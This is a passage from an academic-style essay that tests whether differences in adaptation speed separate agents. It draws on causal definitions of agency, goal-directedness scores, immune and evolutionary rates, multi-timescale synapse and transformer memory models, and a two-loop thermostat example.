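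*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition doesn't require looking for representations. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is very good at blocking water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

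Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the wrong way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

If it tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 30%. An experimenter can change how the world works and give the mouse time to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start trying to go left. The chances also swap if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that changes its policy in both cases passes the test.

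A further experiment separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that labels which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy available.

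Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But they do count the thermostat *together with the process that created it*, because a designer who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. They treat a network that has finished reinforcement learning in the same way. With its weights frozen, it generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, although training in the changed world would have produced a different network. So they count the network and its training process together as an agent, but generally not the network alone.

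When a policy is frozen, the slow process is sensitive to consequences and the fast one acts. If agency needs both, the two processes together form a single agent, and the difference in speed lies inside it. This is a serious problem for the idea that a gap in speed separates one agent from another.

Lange and Sprekeler's exploring networks can pass the test on their own, because they were sensitive to the consequences of their actions within a single lifetime, at least for the kind of change that training had prepared them for. The networks that never touched the risky lever could pass only in combination with the training that made them. So the test separates two groups that had the same timescales.

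One could object that the exploring networks also had a fixed policy, if "policy" means a rule that takes a whole lifetime of experience as its input. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by imagining many repeated episodes. A change to the world lasts through all of them, and the experimenter measures the policy once learning has settled. So the test does rely on a difference in speed, because the policy has to stay fixed long enough to count as a policy, and the change has to last long enough for the system to learn about it. But this difference is between acting and learning, and even a system with only one adaptation process has it.

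*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) shows the role of time with a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the rewards. A step-by-step diagram of the program shows only that each new policy depends on the previous policy, the last action and the last reward. No single step looks like the pursuit of a goal. If all the steps are combined into one diagram of the end result of learning, the policy depends directly on how the rewards work, which is what the causal test detects. The program therefore counts as an agent only in a description that covers enough time for learning to finish.

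A weakness of the test is that the experimenter has to distinguish ordinary events, such as where the cheese is today, from the mechanisms behind them, such as how often it is on the right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the theory doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism, so the same mouse counts as an agent only if the model labels some variables as mechanisms. (MacDermott worked on both papers.) The same problem arises with the Sokoban network, which plans another route if a wall blocks its first. One could call the wall a change in what the network's actions do, in which case the frozen network adapts, or a new input to an unchanged rule.

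The number of agents can also depend on the model. Many reinforcement learning systems have a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. In a detailed model, the test finds two agents: the actor, which aims for a high rating from the critic, and the critic, which aims for accurate predictions. In a coarser model of the same system, it finds one. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. But when a person and a robot share the same goal, the algorithm merges them into one agent, which they regard as a mistake to fix in later work. Because the current algorithm distinguishes agents by their goals, it would count two learners with the same goal as one agent, however much their speeds differed.

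### Run-time authority and scores for goal-directedness

A recent proposal from control engineering is stricter about what a system must do for itself. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as the authority to change parts of one's own control system while it is running. They distinguish five levels:

1. The system follows a fixed rule.
2. It adjusts its own parameters and keeps a memory.
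3. It chooses among ready-made strategies or tools.
4. It rearranges how its components work together.
5. It revises its goals or designs new ways of pursuing them.

A system at the first level may be fully autonomous, running without outside help, but Eslami and Yu don't call it agentic. The homeostat would be at about the second level, as would a heater that slowly tuned its own k. That heater would rank above a chess engine with fixed weights that could beat any human. This seems wrong as a general theory of agency, but Eslami and Yu mainly want to know when such systems stay stable, and each new kind of authority adds a new way for them to go out of control. Speed matters here because standard guarantees of stability require parameters to change slowly enough and switches between strategies not to come too often, much as the homeostat has to give each setting time to work. Slow adjustment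 therefore makes a system safer to run but doesn't give it its authority.

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness as a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their score compares two predictions of what the system will do. One comes from a model that pursues the goal with whatever level of skill fits the behaviour best, and the other is pure chance. For a mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

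0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A system that can't affect an outcome scores zero for it, so a positive score requires the outward half of a closed loop, the system's effect on the world. Easier goals also earn lower scores. In a small simulated world with a cliff, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it was four squares wide, because more policies would reach the larger goal by accident.

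A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so researchers have to choose sensible outcomes to test. And because the score describes behaviour in one setting, it may not distinguish a real goal from something that only coincides with it in that setting. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and suggest that looking inside a network might eventually work better. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, instead measures the distance from an ideal agent, but acknowledges that the formal grounds for this are weak.

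The score does not depend on how a policy came about. A frozen network and a learning animal that behaved identically in a given setting would get the same score, whether the behaviour took a day or a million years to develop.

### Six systems compared

The table applies the main criteria to six systems discussed earlier. "Timescale gap" means that two processes both adapt, but at very different speeds. "Causal test" refers to the definition in *Discovering Agents*, which Kenton and colleagues did not apply to evolution or bacteria. The table omits the criteria from biology about individuality and norms.

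Evolution would produce different animals if their traits affected survival differently, which looks like a pass, but it isn't clear that a population has a policy of its own. Gradient descent has an explicit objective in its code, but a number that measures error may not represent any outcome in the world. A bacterium readjusts its receptors, but if a researcher reversed the effect of its signalling on its motor, the cell would presumably swim away from food for the rest of its life. Even an animal that learns may not represent a goal every time it acts, because animals can also act from habit.

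The timescale gap and the causal test partly overlap, since both require something to adapt. Neither corresponds closely to closed loops or goal representations.

| System | Timescale gap | Closed loop | Goal representation | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Yes, where the animals learn | Yes | No | Contested: populations adapt, but may have no policy |
| Gradient descent | Only if the network it trains also learns in use | Contested: no with fixed data, perhaps if the network produces its own data | Contested: it has an objective, but perhaps not a represented outcome | Passes together with the network it trains |
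| Thermostat | No | Yes | Contested: the dial setting | Passes only together with its designer |
| Bacterium | Yes, between evolution and receptor adjustment | Yes | No, as far as anyone knows | Contested: its receptors readjust, but its steering rule may not |
| Frozen planner (the Sokoban network) | Contested: only if planning counts as adaptation | Yes | Contested: it represents routes, but its objective is less clear | Contested: passes with its training, and alone only if replanning counts |
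| Learning animal | Yes | Yes | Yes for some actions, contested for habits | Yes |

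## When the speeds form a continuum

Anyone filling in the "timescale gap" column has to decide how large a ratio counts as a gap. The guppy's ratio of 1,800 is surely large enough and 1.1 is surely too small, but many systems fall in between, and some change at many speeds at once. The boundary between one agent and another might fade gradually as the ratio shrinks, or it might depend on something other than the ratio.

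### Selection over days and years

Selection can also act among cells inside a single animal. During an infection, B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, gather in temporary clusters called germinal centres. Their antibody genes mutate rapidly, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the pathogen multiply. *Optimality of Mutation and Selection in Germinal Centers* models B cells that divide four times a day, with about half of the daughter cells carrying a new mutation. Half of these mutations have no effect, 30% kill the cell and 20% alter how well the antibody binds. A line of cells therefore gains a mutation that affects binding about every two and a half days.

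A generation of B cells lasts about six hours, and a generation of guppies nearly a thousand times as long, but the B cells' binding takes more than one generation to improve substantially. *Computational Model Reveals a Stochastic Mechanism behind Germinal Center Clonal Bursts* describes a simulation in which binding barely improved in the first days, when the cells divided without competing, and rose steadily after day 10. If a substantial improvement takes about two weeks, B cells adapt more slowly than a guppy learns but roughly 130 times faster than guppies evolve.

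The pace also varies during the process. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* found that B cells in mice largely stop mutating during rapid bursts of division, which protects good antibodies from harmful mutations while there is no selection. Some of the change isn't adaptation. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* found that the mutations that accumulate are partly those that improve binding and partly those that occur most often.

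Selection among B cells is much faster than selection among guppies, but it is no more like an agent. Cells that bind better to the antigen leave more descendants, and nothing in that process represents the end of the infection. Someone might still call the whole immune system an agent, but presumably because of what it detects and how it responds.

Whole species can evolve quickly too. According to *How does genetic architecture affect eco-evolutionary dynamics?*, populations commonly evolve within a few generations, fast enough to influence changes in numbers, food and predators while those changes are still under way. Ecologists traditionally assumed that evolution was much slower than these changes. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a disturbed world* gives the example of a fishery in which the cod's age and size at maturity evolved in just a few years. This later limited the cod's recovery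 when fishing stopped.

*How fast is fast?* (DeLong, Forbes and colleagues, 2016) compares the two speeds in 21 cases from 15 studies, on organisms ranging from algae to bighorn sheep. For each case, it sets the proportional change per generation in a trait, such as body length, against that in population size. Traits changed a quarter as fast as population size on average, and generally no more than two-thirds as fast. At the average ratio, a population that grew by 40% in a generation would change in mean body length by 10%. The typical difference in nature is probably larger, because the cases came partly from research into rapid evolution. Some of the trait changes were direct effects of conditions on growth rather than genetic changes.

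A ratio of four between numbers and traits isn't a timescale gap in the strict sense, because a rise in numbers isn't adaptation. It does show that evolution can nearly keep pace with the conditions that drive it. The model that DeLong and colleagues start from also suggests that there is no natural cut-off. In that model, the speed of a trait relative to the speed of the population is

(h²v² / z) × ∂(log W)/∂z

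Here z is the trait's average value, h²v² measures its heritable variation, and the last term measures how steeply fitness W changes with the trait. All of these can vary smoothly, so the ratio can too.

The ratio can even change within one population. *Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production?* models microbes in a vessel with a steady flow of nutrients. It defines δ as the time that ecological changes take to settle, divided by the time that evolution takes. When δ is far below 1, the ecology settles before the microbes evolve much, and when δ is near 1, both change together. Because δ is proportional to the variation in how fast the microbes take up food, it would fall tenfold if selection removed nine-tenths of that variation and the average stayed the same. A population's δ could fall from near 1 to far below 1 in this way while selection worked exactly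 as before, and it would be strange if an agent appeared as a result.

### A synapse with ten speeds

In these cases one can still compare two processes, but memory in the brain may involve a whole series of speeds. The more easily a synapse (a connection between neurons) changes, the better it stores new memories, but the sooner it loses old ones. *Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) proposes a model in which every synapse has parts that change easily, parts that resist change, and others in between.

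They compare a synapse to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse. Learning adds or removes liquid there, and the change spreads slowly along the row. If u_k is the level in beaker k, C_k is the beaker's size and g_k is the width of the tube to the next beaker, then for a beaker in the middle of the row

C_k du_k/dt = g_{k−1} (u_{k−1} − u_k) + g_k (u_{k+1} − u_k)

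Liquid can flow in both directions, so the later beakers also affect the first. In the most efficient version, each beaker is twice as large as the one before it, and each tube is half as wide. Doubling the size and halving the flow makes each beaker respond four times more slowly than the one before it. In a row of ten, the last beaker responds 4⁹, or about 260,000, times more slowly than the first.

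The strength of a memory in this model is roughly proportional to 1/√t, where t is the memory's age, so a memory a hundred times older is only about ten times weaker. The number of memories a network can keep grows almost in proportion to its number of synapses. In the earlier models that Benna and Fusi wanted to improve on, it grew at best with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many synapses held at most ten times as many memories.

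The factor of four comes from the model, not from a measurement, but experiments support the general idea. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) reports that synapses consolidate changes in several phases. One hypothesis includes at least four steps, from setting a temporary tag to finally stabilizing the synapse's strength. The slowest parts of such a model would have to change over years, perhaps through molecular switches with two stable states. Critics have called models of this kind too abstract. *Storing and retrieving long-term memories* (2018) replies that an older model of this kind explains a specific experiment, in which a synapse released a stored change when its neuron fired again.

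The row of beakers is a problem for anyone who uses gaps in speed to separate agents. Adjacent beakers differ in speed by at most a factor of four, but the first and last differ by far more than a guppy's evolution and learning do. If a factor of four is too small to separate agents, there is no boundary anywhere in the row. If it is large enough, each synapse contains ten agents.

### Filling the gap in a language model

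Engineers have built a similar range of speeds into language models. Behrouz and colleagues describe the transformer as a combination of two extremes. Attention recomputes its output from all the available text for every new token, so they give it an infinite update frequency. The feed-forward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, have a frequency of zero once training ends. The researchers compare the result to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones.

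Their alternative, the continuum memory system, replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. A block with weights θ and interval C follows the rule

θ_{i+1} = θ_i − Σ η_t f(θ_t; x_t), if step i is a multiple of C

θ_{i+1} = θ_i, otherwise

The sum covers the steps since the last update, η_t is the step size, and f is the correction the training method gives for input x_t. Suppose a chain has three blocks with update intervals of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, they update 100 times, 10 times and once. If new material overwrites something in the first block, the slower blocks may still hold it. In some versions, training also connects the blocks' starting states, which lets knowledge return from a slower block to a faster one.

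Behrouz and colleagues tested the system by hiding facts in long texts and asking models to retrieve them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on texts of about 16,000 tokens. The two models differ only in their feed-forward blocks.

| What the model must find | Standard transformer | Transformer with continuum memory |
|---|---|---|
| A pass-key | 79.8 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 94.4 |
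| A long identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| One item among many similar ones | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| Answers to several queries | 29.8 | 30.6 |
| Several values | 21.5 | 24.8 |

With shorter texts included, the continuum model did better in 11 of 18 comparisons, worse in 6 and equally well in one. Only its gains on the pass-key task were large.

A second test used Hope, a model that combines continuum memory with a module that modifies itself. Removing the continuum memory raised Hope's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 12.24 to 13.04. It also lowered average accuracy on reasoning questions from 58.1% to 57.3%. The memory helps, but removing most of the other components tested hurt performance more.

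The benefits were clearer when models had to learn one thing after another. Models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. An ordinary model's performance collapsed when it learned the languages in sequence. Each extra memory level reduced this drop, and a model with three extra levels did almost as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately. Behrouz and colleagues still say that forgetting is not "solved", because a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room.

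These tests measure memory, not agency, but the design creates a problem for the idea that agency grows with the gap. The standard transformer has the largest possible gap, since the ratio of its two frequencies is infinite. Continuum memory fills that gap with intermediate blocks, which should make the fast part less of an agent if a wider gap makes it more of one. Yet keeping information from one text to the next would, if anything, help a system pursue a goal over a longer time.

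### A controller with two rates

A small invented model shows what happens when a gap closes completely. It is only an illustration and doesn't represent any of the systems above. Suppose that a room's temperature x moves towards a thermostat's setting s, while a second loop moves the setting to bring the room to a target T:

dx/dt = s − x

ds/dt = (T − x) / r

The first loop works at rate 1 and the second at rate 1/r. The second loop is useful if, for example, a draught holds the room five degrees below the setting. The second loop would then raise the setting to five degrees above the target, and the room would reach the target.

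To see how fast errors disappear, suppose that both x and s approach T in proportion to e^(−λt). Substituting this into the two equations gives λ² − λ + 1/r = 0, so

λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4/r)) / 2

| r | Faster decay rate | Slower decay rate | Ratio | What the room does after the target changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 98 | Approaches the target smoothly |
| 10 | 0.887 | 0.113 | 7.9 | Approaches the target smoothly |
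| 5 | 0.724 | 0.276 | 2.6 | Approaches the target smoothly |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Approaches the target smoothly |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Overshoots by 16%, then swings back and forth |

The two decay rates merge at r = 4, although the second loop is still four times slower than the first. Below r = 4, the temperature oscillates around the target, and the swings shrink at a single rate.

The device is a simple regulator at every value of r, even though this sharp change can look like the point where two systems become one. Whether someone counts it as an agent would presumably depend on whether they count thermostats as agents, not on whether r is 100 or 1.

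The merging point also depends on how the loops connect. If the second loop moved the setting towards the target regardless of the room's temperature, so that ds/dt = (T − s)/r, the decay rates would be 1 and 1/r. They would merge at r = 1, and the room's temperature would never oscillate. Benna and Fusi's beakers don't oscillate either, however similar their speeds, because liquid only flows towards the lower level.

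The same algebra could describe two simple programs, with x as an estimate that a learning program keeps correcting and s as the lesson that a slower program keeps revising. These programs wouldn't become agents when r reached 100. This answers the objection that the device has only one adaptation process because its first loop merely responds.

### Degrees and thresholds

Agency might come in degrees, with a process being more of a separate agent the more its speed differs from that of the process shaping it. Vanchurin and colleagues come closest to this view. One of their principles is that "sufficiently wide frequency gaps" separate levels of organization. They also argue that life needs at least three timescales, for the environment, the body and the genome. But their levels are not agents, and the principle includes no minimum width for the gaps.

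It's also unclear which gap to measure. Ten beakers form 45 pairs, with speed ratios from 4 to about 260,000. A similar problem arises in a single population of lizards, in which DeLong and colleagues found that leg length and the number of toe-pad scales changed at different rates. If agency followed the gap, the lizards' evolution would be more or less of an agent depending on which trait a biologist measured.

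Agency more plausibly comes in degrees along other dimensions. Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, say that the norms a system follows can be stronger or weaker. A system might also represent goals in more or less detail, or have more or less influence on its surroundings. A system that ranks higher on one of these dimensions need not rank higher on the others.

López-Díaz and Gershenson make this idea more precise by proposing a partial order, rather than assuming that every system has a place on a single scale of agency. They start with their model of a cell and remove relations one at a time. One diagram ranks below another if the second keeps every relation in the first. If each has a relation that the other lacks, neither ranks higher. The table uses a simplified form of this ordering.

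| System | Remakes the parts that keep it going | Past states affect what it does | Senses and responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical system with a memory | No | Yes | No |
| Self-maintaining chemical cycle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium ranks above the other three, and the chemical cycle ranks above the system that only has a memory. But the thermostat and the chemical cycle can't be ranked against each other, because each does something the other doesn't. López-Díaz and Gershenson consider this a result rather than a flaw in the classification. They also warn against reading the order as a history of evolution, since a lineage could skip a step or lose a relation it once had.

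If they are right, no single number can measure agency, including the size of a gap. Any two ratios are either equal or one is larger, so a ratio would force a ranking on the thermostat and the chemical cycle. Combining several dimensions into a score would make the ranking depend on how each was weighted. López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend reporting the evidence on each dimension separately, but this may not answer a practical question, such as which of two systems needs closer supervision.

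Their conditions also have thresholds. For example, goal-directedness becomes agency only once it includes anticipation. A partial order therefore doesn't require every condition to come in degrees.

It's also possible that agency has a threshold even though speed does not. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition works this way. A system either meets all three of their conditions or isn't an agent, although agents can differ in how strong their norms are. Critics might doubt that a smooth change could ever produce such a sharp difference, but smooth changes often do. The invented neuron that excited itself through a connection of strength 5 is an example. Replace 5 with a variable strength w, and the constant input of −2.5 with −w/2:

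τ dγ/dt = −γ + wσ(γ) − w/2

The steepest slope of the curve σ is 1/4, so when w is below 4 the neuron has a single resting state and the effect of any brief signal eventually fades. When w is above 4, the neuron has two stable states, and its state can record which signal it received. The ability to hold a memory indefinitely therefore appears as w passes 4. The time constant τ determines how fast the neuron reaches a resting state but does not affect how many it has. Agency is different from memory, but it could also have a threshold that stays the same when the system speeds up or slows down.

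Reflexes are a hard case for a threshold view. Barandiaran and colleagues ask how to treat a reflex that helps an organism but works independently of the rest of the organism, and they leave the question open. They require the whole agent to be involved in modulating its interaction with its environment, so the answer depends on how connected the reflex is to the rest of the agent.

### How much depends on the modeller

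Some of these judgements also depend on how a researcher describes the system. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to change the conditions of its interaction with the environment, but concede that the difference between this modulation and ordinary coupling is "often a matter of choice for the modeler".

The two-loop thermostat illustrates how speed affects that choice. When r is 100, the room covers about 95% of the distance to a fixed setting in 3 units of time, while the setting moves by at most 3% of the room's initial distance from the target. A modeller can therefore treat the setting as a fixed condition and describe its slow drift separately, as modulation. When r is 2, the setting and the temperature change together, so predicting either requires a model of both.

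A large gap makes it easy to study the fast part on its own, with everything slower treated as a fixed background. This may be a large part of why a gap seems to mark off an agent. But things that aren't agents can be easy to study separately too, such as a cup of coffee cooling in a slowly warming room.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue, however, that a modeller can't simply rewrite every condition as another variable, and give the example of a diver's relation to the edge of a cliff. They also see the remaining freedom as a problem to solve. Ideally, they say, one could apply the definition to a mathematical model almost automatically, without knowing what the variables stand for.

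The choice of description doesn't make the answer arbitrary. Someone mapping a coast from a plane will draw a different map from someone on the beach, but either map can be wrong. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask researchers to state the phenomenon, the boundary and the period of interest in advance, then repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices. A result that holds for most of those choices probably reflects the system more than the description.

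The number of speeds in a system can fail this test. Benna and Fusi begin with a row of 31 identical beakers connected by identical tubes. They then merge neighbours into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and adjust the tubes. The resulting five unequal beakers lose a memory in much the same way as the original 31. Counting agents by counting speeds would therefore give different answers for nearly the same behaviour, because the first description has identical parts and the second has five parts with different speeds.

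### Vague boundaries

The fact that gaps come in all sizes doesn't by itself refute the speed thesis. Day turns into night at no exact moment, but noon and midnight still differ in light, temperature and which animals are awake.

Similarly, no single step along the row of beakers separates short-term from long-term storage, but the first beaker picks up new information quickly and the last keeps it for a long time. The difference between fast and slow memory is therefore real, although its boundary is vague. A defender of the speed thesis could say the same about agents. Perhaps a ratio of 1,800 clearly separates two agents, a ratio of one clearly doesn't, and antibody selection and a continuum memory are borderline cases.

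This defence works only if the clear cases differ in agency, as noon and midnight differ in light. The two-loop thermostat has a wide gap when r is 100 and none when r is 1, but it is the same simple regulator in both cases.
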